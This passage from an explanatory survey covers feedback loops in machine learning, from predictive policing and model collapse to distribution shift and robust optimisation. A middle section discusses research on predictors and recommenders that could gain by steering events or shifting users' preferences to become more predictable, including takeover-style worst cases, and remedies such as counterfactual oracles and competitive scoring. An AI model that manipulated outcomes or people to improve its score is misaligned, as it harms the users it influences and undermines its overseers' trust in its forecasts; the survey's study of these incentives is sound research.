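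Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the data. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department should keep 10% of the incidents they discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Inverse propensity weighting in the hiring study uses the same idea.

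They tested the remedy on the prediction model used by PredPol, a commercial system, by simulating years of policing in Oakland. Without the remedy, each area's share of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at its share of crime. With it, the share of patrols fluctuated around the share of crime, though the predictions remained noisy.

These are simulations, not records of what any police force did. They assume that patrols discover crime at its true rate and do not change it, whereas real patrols may deter crime. Ensign and colleagues warn that runaway feedback remains possible, and their remedy may fail, if residents of some areas report less crime or officers are more likely to notice some offences than others.

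### When models label their own training data

Feedback can also occur without any change in people's behaviour, if a model's outputs enter the next training set. In Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors, users post photographs online with the program's tags, and its developer later collects them to train a new version. Each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model. Suppose that a model's labels are never more than c percentage points more biased than its training data. Taori and Hashimoto call c the calibration error, though it concerns the bias of a set of labels rather than the accuracy of probabilities. They prove that the bias of the model's labels never exceeds that of the original human data by more than

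(m + k)/m × c.

The formula comes from solving for the level at which the bias would settle. If b is the excess bias in the training data, the model's labels have an excess of b + c. People's labels have none, so the average excess in new data is k(b + c)/(m + k). The bias stops changing when this average equals b, which gives b = kc/m. The model's excess is then b + c = (m + k)c/m.

If people supply 1,000 new tags per round and the model supplies 4,000, an error of 2 points can grow to at most 10. If people and the model each supply half the tags, the limit is 4 points. The limit depends on the share of human tags as well as on the model, and it holds for any number of rounds.

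Taori and Hashimoto tested it in three experiments. The first used small images of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the added bias, though it was small here.

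The second experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The initial model labelled 90% of the people as women, 20 points too many. Even when people supplied half of the new labels, the bound allowed an excess of 40 points, which would put the share above 100%, so the bound placed no limit on it. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities that mostly involved men, the share labelled as men rose.

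In the third, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences and produced 80% of each round's new examples. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more probable candidates. The other used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated c from the first model alone, and later models could have a larger error.

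By contrast, the share of sentences with toxic language fell from 23% in the original data to 14.5% in the first models' outputs. With feedback, it stayed at 14.5% under sampling and fell to 11.5% under beam search. Feedback can therefore amplify a model's departures from its data in either direction, including one that most people would welcome.

Taori and Hashimoto also trained a version for five times as long, until it had largely memorised its examples. As they expected from research on image classifiers, this version behaved more like a sampler, and beam search produced only 0.8 quotation marks by the end. But it was far worse at predicting new text, so the experiment was more a test of the explanation than a practical remedy.

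### Model collapse and fresh data

If people supply no new examples, m is zero and the bound is infinite. Shumailov and colleagues studied this case in a 2024 *Nature* paper and called the deterioration of models trained on the outputs of earlier models "model collapse". Seddik, Chen and colleagues explain in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) that the tails of the original distribution disappear, so models stop producing rare things.

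Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 words of training data for its successor. The probability that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't, a successor that copies frequencies will give it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Common words are very unlikely to disappear this way.

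Hardt shows that a model trained with log loss on unlimited samples of its own output stays exactly as it was, so the word could not go missing. Collapse of this kind therefore comes from finite samples, and larger samples slow it down. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies simple cases and finds that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. For a normal distribution, the spread shrinks to zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

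Replacing all the training data in every round is the worst case. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that the loss of variety is then inevitable, however large the model. Seddik and colleagues also find collapse unavoidable with only synthetic data, but for mixtures with real data they estimate a maximum amount of synthetic data below which collapse can be avoided. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which the error stays bounded because developers keep the original human data and add generated data to it.

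Hardt's calculation for language models is even more optimistic. If a share λ of each round's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, the gap between the model's probabilities and those of human text is multiplied by λ each round. With 10% fresh text, the gap halves in about seven rounds. The calculation leaves out sampling error, which caused the collapse in the missing-word example, so it does not show that 10% would be enough to prevent collapse in practice.

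Keeping an archive of good human text protects against collapse, but if the archive contains a systematic error, that error lasts a very long time. When developers never discard anything, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the first model's errors fade much more slowly. Hardt finds that after t rounds the gap is roughly proportional to t⁻ˢ, where s is the fresh share of each round's additions. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds if s is one half, and about 1,000 times as many if s is one tenth.

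Average quality can also stay high while rare material disappears. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* cites an argument that collapse may affect marginalised communities and languages with little training text earlier and more severely, because they are in the tails of the distribution. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that, within a given number of rounds, a model will produce less than a set fraction of the original amount of a rare kind of output. These results all treat human text as a fixed reference, but people who use language models may come to write and think differently.

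### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The Act sets no numerical limit for this risk and doesn't prescribe a method. The developer of an image tagger might raise the share of human labels, and the developer of a policing system might filter discovered incidents.

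The obligation does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products covered by EU safety legislation. Even then, the obligation will not cover models that never learn from new data. The radiotherapy model was such a system when the hospital first used it, and survival in the fast-growing group had already halved before any retraining.

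## Whether predictors are rewarded for making the world more predictable

In the coin example, the forecast with the lowest expected error was an exaggerated one that pushed the chance of heads further from 50%. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have made the stronger claim that a system scored on accuracy may do better by influencing events so that they become easier to predict. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a forecasting system that is meant to be as accurate as possible but ends up interfering with the world. According to the essay *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the story includes self-fulfilling forecasts of share prices and a nudge towards "legibility and predictability".

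### A bank run at 50% or 95%

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Customers trust the newspaper, so a forecast of 50% makes the chance of a run 50%, and a forecast of 95% makes it 95%. Either forecast is correct once it is in print. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error of a forecast f, for an event whose actual chance is p, into two parts:

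(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The term (p − f)² is zero for both forecasts. The term p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome, is 0.25 for the 50% run and 0.0475 for the 95% run, so the forecaster gets a better score when the run is nearly certain. Log loss ranks the two the same way, at 0.693 and 0.199. In ordinary forecasting, no forecast can change p(1 − p), so it doesn't affect which forecast is best.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more complicated version, in which a published forecast f changes the chance of a run to

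f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are then honest, meaning that they match the chance of a run they produce. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecast of 100% scores better than any of them, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, which gives an expected squared error of 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore false, and it leaves the bank in more danger than any honest forecast would. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never honest. In their simulations, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

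### Predictable is different from unchanged

A reward for predictability differs from status-quo bias because the term p(1 − p) depends on how certain the outcome is, not on how closely it resembles the past. If the bank has never had a run, a 95% chance of one is a drastic change, yet it scores the same as a 5% chance. The reward can favour keeping things as they are when the present is already predictable, but it favours change when the present is uncertain.

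Rubi and Johannes write in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence. A predictor could bring about such a world only if it had enormous influence and its training rewarded it for using that influence.

### When training creates the incentive

An incentive here means only that some behaviour would improve the score. It doesn't imply that the program wants anything or that training will ever produce the behaviour.

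Training on a fixed dataset does not reward influence on the data. Last year's exam results were on record before the teacher began, so every candidate rule is scored against the same results and none can reduce its loss by changing them. Retraining on newer data does not reward influence either, as long as each round treats the latest data as fixed. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, repeated retraining moves a first forecast of 55% down to 10% and a first forecast of 65% up to 90%. The first forecast determines where the process settles, regardless of how predictable the final outcome is.

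The incentive to make outcomes more predictable appears when someone compares models on outcomes that their own forecasts influenced. Suppose a publisher of bank-run forecasts tests two models in different cities, and one model's forecasts make runs 50% likely while the other's make them 95% likely. If the publisher keeps the model with the smaller error, it will probably keep the second, even though no one intended to cause a run. Reinforcement learning over long periods can have a similar effect because it credits an action with later rewards, including those that result from how the action changed people.

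Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists further routes. A system might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or a model trained only on history might behave differently once it can detect that its answers affect events. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data cannot show how such a model will behave, because the data contain no cases in which its forecasts influenced the outcome. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied to Demski that the system might represent a forecaster called Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as itself, and so would not treat its own answers as a means of changing events.

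*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes how online platforms usually compare deployed models. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets a new model while everyone else keeps the old one. The old model continues to shape which content is popular, what creators produce and what data later models learn from, so the test does not measure the effect of full deployment. The test should therefore be less likely to select models for their influence over the whole platform, but it could still favour a model that makes its own small group of users easier to predict.

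### Experiments with selection

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which training methods lead a learner to exploit the incentive to make the world more predictable. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own outputs. In the simplest test, a learner predicts two numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. However, a forecast above 0.5 for the first number makes the second exactly zero at the next step. That forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step, but it removes all uncertainty about the second number at the next.

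Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often came to forecast more than 0.5. The loss had not changed, so selection caused the difference.

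In another test, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point immediately and earns it a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to value only immediate reward, which should lead them to defect. A basic reinforcement-learning method defected without selection, but many learners cooperated with selection.

Some learners cooperated even without selection. In three of five runs, a learner using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and Q-learning credits those rewards to the current action. Designing a system to ignore the future therefore doesn't always make it do so.

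Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. Every 10 steps, population-based training selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy. Accuracy rose faster than without selection, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and the audience typically ended up with only one type of user. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, and reduced them when it was lower. The simulation's rules guaranteed that users would change somewhat, so the result concerns how much selection added. Real readers may also react differently.

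As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any benefit from its influence went to another learner. This worked in the two simple tests, apart from some failures in small populations, but it did not work well for the news recommender.

### Recommender systems that change their users

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the claim that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. The paper adds that this is hard to detect, because a recommender that keeps learning may also become more accurate when it learns more about its users or when they change for other reasons.

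*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. It proposes checking for this before deployment. A model trained on past interactions predicts how preferences would change under a new recommender, and the designers penalise changes outside a range of "safe shifts", such as those that would occur without the recommender. The predictions worked well in simulated experiments. On a real platform, though, designers would need to know how preferences develop without a recommender, and the platform's records may contain few such cases.

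A real recommender can respond strongly to changes in behaviour. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. According to Luo, the campaign revealed a high demand for the content it promoted, which ordinary use had not shown, and the recommender learned from the new data and changed what it offered.

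This is good evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the recommender gained by making people predictable. The campaign was a human decision, and the measured result was more viewing. A system trained to increase viewing is rewarded when people watch more, even if their choices become more erratic.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Requiring calibration rather than low error would be one way to avoid rewarding extreme outcomes. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people react to them, but that these forecasts can be useless.

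In Perdomo's example, the forecaster cannot tell one case from another. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast. If the forecast is higher than 50%, the chance is one point below it. No single forecast therefore matches the event's chance. But if the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a number very slightly above 50%, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% of the time after the second. The average is about 50%, close to both forecasts, so any calibration test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike will find almost no error.

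The squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so they explain none of that variance. No fixed forecast does noticeably worse in this example. A forecaster who always said 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and one who always said 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would have a squared error of only 0.01. Retraining would not correct the calibrated forecasts, because they are performatively stable.

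Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to actively steer outcomes, which is what worries alignment researchers. The example shows that calibration is too weak a standard, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0% to 100%. If the event is a patient's death, that choice matters far more than the error. Someone would have to build the preference into the loss, which would then measure more than accuracy.

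### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In alignment research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, the answer stays hidden while an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. On all other occasions the oracle gets no reward, and its run ends before people see the answer. The reward is

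R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the quantity F. With a suitable score, the best answer is E[F | erasure], the average value of F if nobody reads the answer. Influencing readers cannot raise the reward, because there are no readers when the answer counts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits correctly when its forecasts were hidden but remained wrong when they were public. For example, it would forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 without a public forecast, but publishing that number would raise the profit to 7.8. A public forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6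 × 10.5 = 10.5.

An investor would find the forecast of 6 misleading, but the same kind of forecast is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. A counterfactual oracle can describe the danger they would face without the warning.

The design needs questions that an automatic system can score without being open to manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for instance, someone must test the treatment even when the answer has been erased. Learning is also slow, because erasing 1% of answers gives only one training example per 100 questions.

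After an erasure, people must also not ask another oracle the same question, because the hidden answer would then be scored in a world that another oracle had influenced. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to be tempted to ask again, perhaps in different words. They also imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer is hidden but people read the other's, so the only pair of answers consistent with both conditions may be a self-fulfilling forecast.

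### Setting predictors against each other

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. If a forecast affects events only through the decision, it cannot change what happens once that decision is fixed. But the forecaster can still influence which decision people make. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that can be applied to a choice between two medical treatments. Treatment A gives a 50% chance of recovery and treatment B gives 25%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If both forecasts are honest, the doctor chooses A and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the doctor chooses B, so the false forecast is never tested and the honest forecast for B has an expected squared error of only 0.1875.

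Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. In one version, the doctor relies on the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If both forecasters give A a 20% chance, the doctor chooses B and each scores zero. Either forecaster can then gain by giving the true chance, 50%. The doctor would choose A, and the honest forecaster would have an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the other. If both are honest, neither gains by steering the doctor towards B, because the easier prediction would help them equally.

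Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition of this kind can guarantee both the best decision and honest forecasts about it. An incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident. In a simulation with eight decisions and eight outcomes, Hudson let models learn from their influence on the decision. Without competition, the models became accurate about the decisions people took but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. Competitive scoring prevented this and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

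The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters have different information. The list of decisions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecast of a disappointing lunch could lead the professor to order something cheap, which would make a disappointing lunch more likely.

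Boeken and colleagues instead propose estimating p(1 − p) and subtracting it from the score, leaving only (p − f)². The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each decision taken under the same forecast, so it could work for thousands of similar loans but not for a single bank run. If the newspaper could use this score, forecasts of 50% and 95% would both have an expected error of zero. The newspaper would no longer gain from a near-certain run, but it would have no reason to avoid one either.

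## Adapting to distribution shift

Developers can try to update an outdated model by reweighting its training data, correcting its outputs or retraining it. Which of these works depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of cases P(X) changes but the relation P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes. In concept drift, the relation P(Y|X) changes.

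If more students than last year have homework averages between 40 and 50, but 30% of them still pass, that is covariate shift. The model's forecast of 30% is still right for each of these students, but last year's figures for the overall pass rate and the model's average error are out of date. If the exam gets harder and only 20% of them pass, that is concept drift, and the forecast is wrong. A flu outbreak is an example of label shift. Flu causes the same symptoms as before but is more common, so a model trained before the outbreak will underestimate the chance that a patient has it.

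These kinds of shift overlap. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too, since a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu when flu is common. Holzinger and Colletti note that the kinds rarely occur alone, and *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) treats change over time as a mixture of all three. Correcting for one kind can therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

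### Importance weighting for a changed mix of cases

Under covariate shift, the old records are still accurate but come in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting gives each record the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and training minimises the weighted loss

(1/n) × [w(X₁)ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + … + w(Xₙ)ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ)].

If the 40–50 band held 20% of last year's students and holds 40% of this year's, each old record from the band gets a weight of 2. Every other record gets a weight of 0.75, provided the mix outside the band is the same. The weighted average of the losses on the old records then estimates the loss on this year's students before anyone knows their results.

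Weighting matters most for models too simple to fit every kind of case. Such a model fits some cases at the expense of others, and the weights shift its accuracy towards the cases it will be used on. A very flexible model with plenty of data would learn the same P(Y|X) with or without weights. With either kind of model, the method carries the old P(Y|X) forward.

The method fails if the old data contain no cases of some new kind, because the model then has to extrapolate, as AI weather models do when they forecast record heat. If the old data contain only a few such cases, the method is unreliable. For example, if a kind of case made up 10 of 1,000 old records and makes up half of the new cases, those ten records carry half the total weight. The method also requires that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and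 colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that this assumption often fails in real datasets.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Label shift allows a correction without any retraining. Suppose a clinic's model learned from records in which 10% of patients had flu, and it gives a new patient a 50% chance of flu. The base rate has since risen to 30%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of flu given a patient's symptoms are

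[P(flu) / P(no flu)] × [P(symptoms | flu) / P(symptoms | no flu)].

If patients with and without flu have the same symptoms as before, only the first factor has changed. The clinic should therefore multiply the model's odds by

(0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 3.86.

A probability of 50% means odds of 1, so the new odds are 3.86 and the new probability is 3.86/4.86, or about 79%. A patient the old model puts at 21% now has a slightly better than even chance of having flu. The clinic will miss that patient if it treats everyone above 50% without correcting the model.

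The correction leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, and the AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. A clinic that monitored only the AUC would therefore see nothing wrong. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on medical AI, lists changing disease prevalence among the reasons calibration deteriorates, and argues for treating calibration error over time as a primary clinical risk.

The clinic can sometimes estimate the new base rate before it has any test results. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a cough, and 20% of other patients do. At a base rate of 10%, 26% of all patients have a cough, and 31% of those have flu. If the share with a cough rises to 38%, the new base rate p must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.38, which gives p = 30%. A patient with a cough then has a 63% chance of having flu.

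But the coughs might instead be due to a neighbouring clinic that has started to refer everyone with a cough, whatever the cause. That would be covariate shift, and the chance of flu for a patient with a cough would still be 31%. The count of coughs is the same in both cases, so the clinic needs test results, or someone who knows about the referrals, to choose between 31% and 63%. The correction also fails if a new strain of flu causes different symptoms.

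### Recent data and retraining

Neither correction is generally enough for concept drift, because the old records describe a relation that no longer holds. The developer needs newly labelled data and has to decide how much weight to give the older data. Training only on the latest month's data keeps the model current but may leave too few records for reliable estimates.

Jeong and colleagues analyse this trade-off by treating shift as the sum of many small, random changes. Pooling all periods works best when the main problem is a shortage of records. If the main problem is drift, and each period depends mostly on the one before, it is best to put most of the weight on the latest data. More complicated drift favours weights that decay exponentially with age. With a half-life of nine weeks, for example, a year-old record counts about 2% as much as a new one.

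In tests on 15 stock-market indexes, weights estimated by their method predicted volatility better than pooling or using only the last ten weeks, but only about as well as ordinary exponential weights. The theory covers the random changes that remain after a developer accounts for trends and known breaks, so it would not help an exam department anticipate a reform.

Testing can also keep the most valuable data out of training. Developers often hold back their newest records to choose between models, as *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of eight industrial datasets, does. Cai and Ye found that models predicted the future better when the newest records went into training. Even holding back records at random improved the results, though it made them less stable.

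Retraining has drawbacks too, so institutions also have to decide when to do it. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared a fixed schedule with two triggers, a limit on the model's recent error rate and a statistical test for changes in its errors. In simulated streams of 10,000 cases, the relation between features and outcomes began to change halfway through, and each method could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy in the second half for a model that was not updated between retrainings.

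| | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Noise often set off the error limit, using up most of its retrainings before the change began. The statistical test tended to miss gradual change altogether. Triggers did better when the relation kept switching back and forth, but that advantage could be due to chance.

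When Dasari instead updated the model slightly after every case, the schedule for full retraining made no practical difference, and skipping full retraining altogether worked just as well. The study used a simple linear model and assumed that each outcome was known at once. Outcomes often arrive late, though. A bank must wait three years to be sure that a customer has fully repaid a three-year loan. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that, with delayed outcomes, a learned rule for when to retrain did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so the case for fixed schedules does not hold in general.

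Retraining also picks up changes that the model caused, such as the lower survival of the cancer patients who lost their radiotherapy.

### How much accuracy models lose over time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic measurement of how well models perform on data from after their training period. One task was to identify the gender of American high-school students from yearbook portraits. Models trained on photographs from before 1970 were right 98.0% of the time on other photographs from those years, but only 79.5% on later ones. On another task, predicting which hospital patients would soon be readmitted, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.3%. None of the 13 training methods the paper compared, several of them designed for distribution shift, was consistently better than ordinary training.

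Holzinger and Colletti returned to the yearbook portraits with many cut-off years and a wider range of models. Accuracy was 7 to 14 percentage points lower on future years than on the period a model had trained through. Image networks that pick out fine local detail started out the most accurate but declined the most, from about 93% to about 79%. The steadiest model lost only 7 points, from 69% to 62%. They recommend considering how well a model's accuracy lasts when choosing one, which makes sense for very long gaps, where the models' rankings changed. Averaged over all later years, however, the fast-declining networks were much more accurate than the steadiest model.

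The loss also depends on the task. When the models sorted scientific papers by subject, most lost only about 3 points of AUC. All the models used a language model that had already learned the relevant vocabulary from other text.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) notes that a model's accuracy may fall because newer cases are harder, even if the model is not out of date. A fairer test compares an old model with an updated one on the same new cases. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, did this with a model that summarises news. The version trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) in later months than one updated monthly, so at least that much of its poorer performance came from age.

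### Extrapolating the trend

All these methods wait for data about the change. A more ambitious approach is to work out how the model's parameters have moved from one period to the next and continue the movement. If θₜ is the latest set of parameters and θₜ₋₁ the one before, the simplest version uses

θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where α sets how far to go. Madaan and colleagues tried this, along with several ways of averaging past models, on news, scientific papers, satellite images and yearbook portraits. No method consistently beat simply using the latest model. The best α was sometimes negative, which means that stepping back towards the older model would have worked better than continuing the trend.

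Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*. Their method trains on all past periods together and lets only a small part of the model vary with time, which makes the trend easier to estimate. On real data, it ranked first in nine of ten settings, ahead of ordinary training and of updating the model period by period. The two studies are compatible because Madaan and colleagues combined finished models without access to the older data.

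The newer result shows that a model can learn from history how things are changing instead of repeating the latest pattern. The method still assumes that change follows a structured path. In one artificial test, two crescents of points rotated steadily, and the method classified future positions with over 97% accuracy after training on 15 periods. If the crescents had stopped rotating, extrapolation would have produced the wrong model, and the latest one would still have been correct.

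### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not require a forecast of the change. The developer chooses a set of distributions that the model might meet, and training minimises the largest expected loss over that set:

minimise over θ: max over Q in the set of E_Q[ℓ(Z; θ)].

The set might contain one distribution for each group of users, or every distribution within a certain distance of the training data.

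Suppose a program chooses how formal its suggested messages should be, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nine-tenths of its users prefer −1 and one-tenth prefer 1, and each user's loss is the distance from the preferred value. The average loss is lowest at −1, where the majority lose nothing and the minority lose 2. The worst group's loss is lowest at 0, where everyone loses 1. Protecting the minority in this example raises the average loss fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

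Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when badly served users leave. In their simulation, two groups start out equally large and equally well served. By chance, one group loses a few more users than the other. The next model fits that group slightly worse, so more of its users leave. Under ordinary training, accuracy for the shrinking group usually collapsed sometime after 300 rounds. With distributionally robust optimization (DRO), it stayed at about 80%.

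Their method works even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. If a group makes up at least a share α of users, its distribution is within (1/α − 1)² of the overall one, measured by chi-squared divergence. Limiting the loss for every distribution within that distance therefore limits it for every such group. In practice, training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the amount above it.

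Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets in African-American or Standard American English, using a keyboard that suggested words. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. It made results for Standard American English only slightly worse. But the workers were assigned a dialect, and the researchers did not observe real users leaving.

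The method can focus on the wrong people, because examples with a high loss may be recording errors or unusual members of a group that the model already serves well. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

DRO can also guard against change over time, but the results are mixed. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) applied a worst-case method to predicting suicide risk from hospital records. Its predictions stayed more stable than those of other methods through the pandemic and a change in diagnostic codes. In earlier work, Yao and colleagues treated spans of years as groups. Compared with ordinary training, their version of DRO raised the AUC from 72.9% to 76.9% for predicting deaths in hospital, but lowered accuracy from 45.9% to 39.1% for classifying scientific papers.

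A robust model leaves out the change that happens if its set of possible outcomes is too narrow, and its forecasts become vague if the set is too wide. For example, if the exam department wants protection against any pass rate from 10% to 50% in the 40–50 band, the forecast with the lowest worst-case log loss is 50%. If nothing has changed, that forecast does worse than last year's 30%. The robust model departs from the past here because 50% is the most uncertain rate in the set, and there is no evidence that this rate is more likely or better.

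### Following a change without judging it

Chasalow and Levy observe that research on distribution shift starts from the empirical question of whether two distributions match. Most methods for adapting to shift aim for accuracy on the new distribution, whatever it is. If women's share of chief executives rose from 5% to 10%, an updated image search would show two women among twenty results instead of one. The next update would remove one of them if the share fell back to 5%. Extrapolation can anticipate a change, but only in the direction the data are already moving.

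DRO over groups is a partial exception, because it gives priority to whichever group the model serves worst. Hashimoto and colleagues connect this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that institutions should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. But DRO uses the loss to judge how well the model serves each group, and the loss measures error against the recorded target. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied already predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients but underestimated how ill the Black patients were, so DRO would have changed little.

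## Training with fairness constraints

A fairness constraint requires a model's outputs to meet a condition that compares groups, such as equal approval rates. Developers may accept some loss of accuracy to meet it. Unlike adapting to new data, a fairness constraint can change a gap between groups that persists in the records. But many popular constraints allow the gap to remain, because a model that copied its training labels exactly would satisfy them.

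### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

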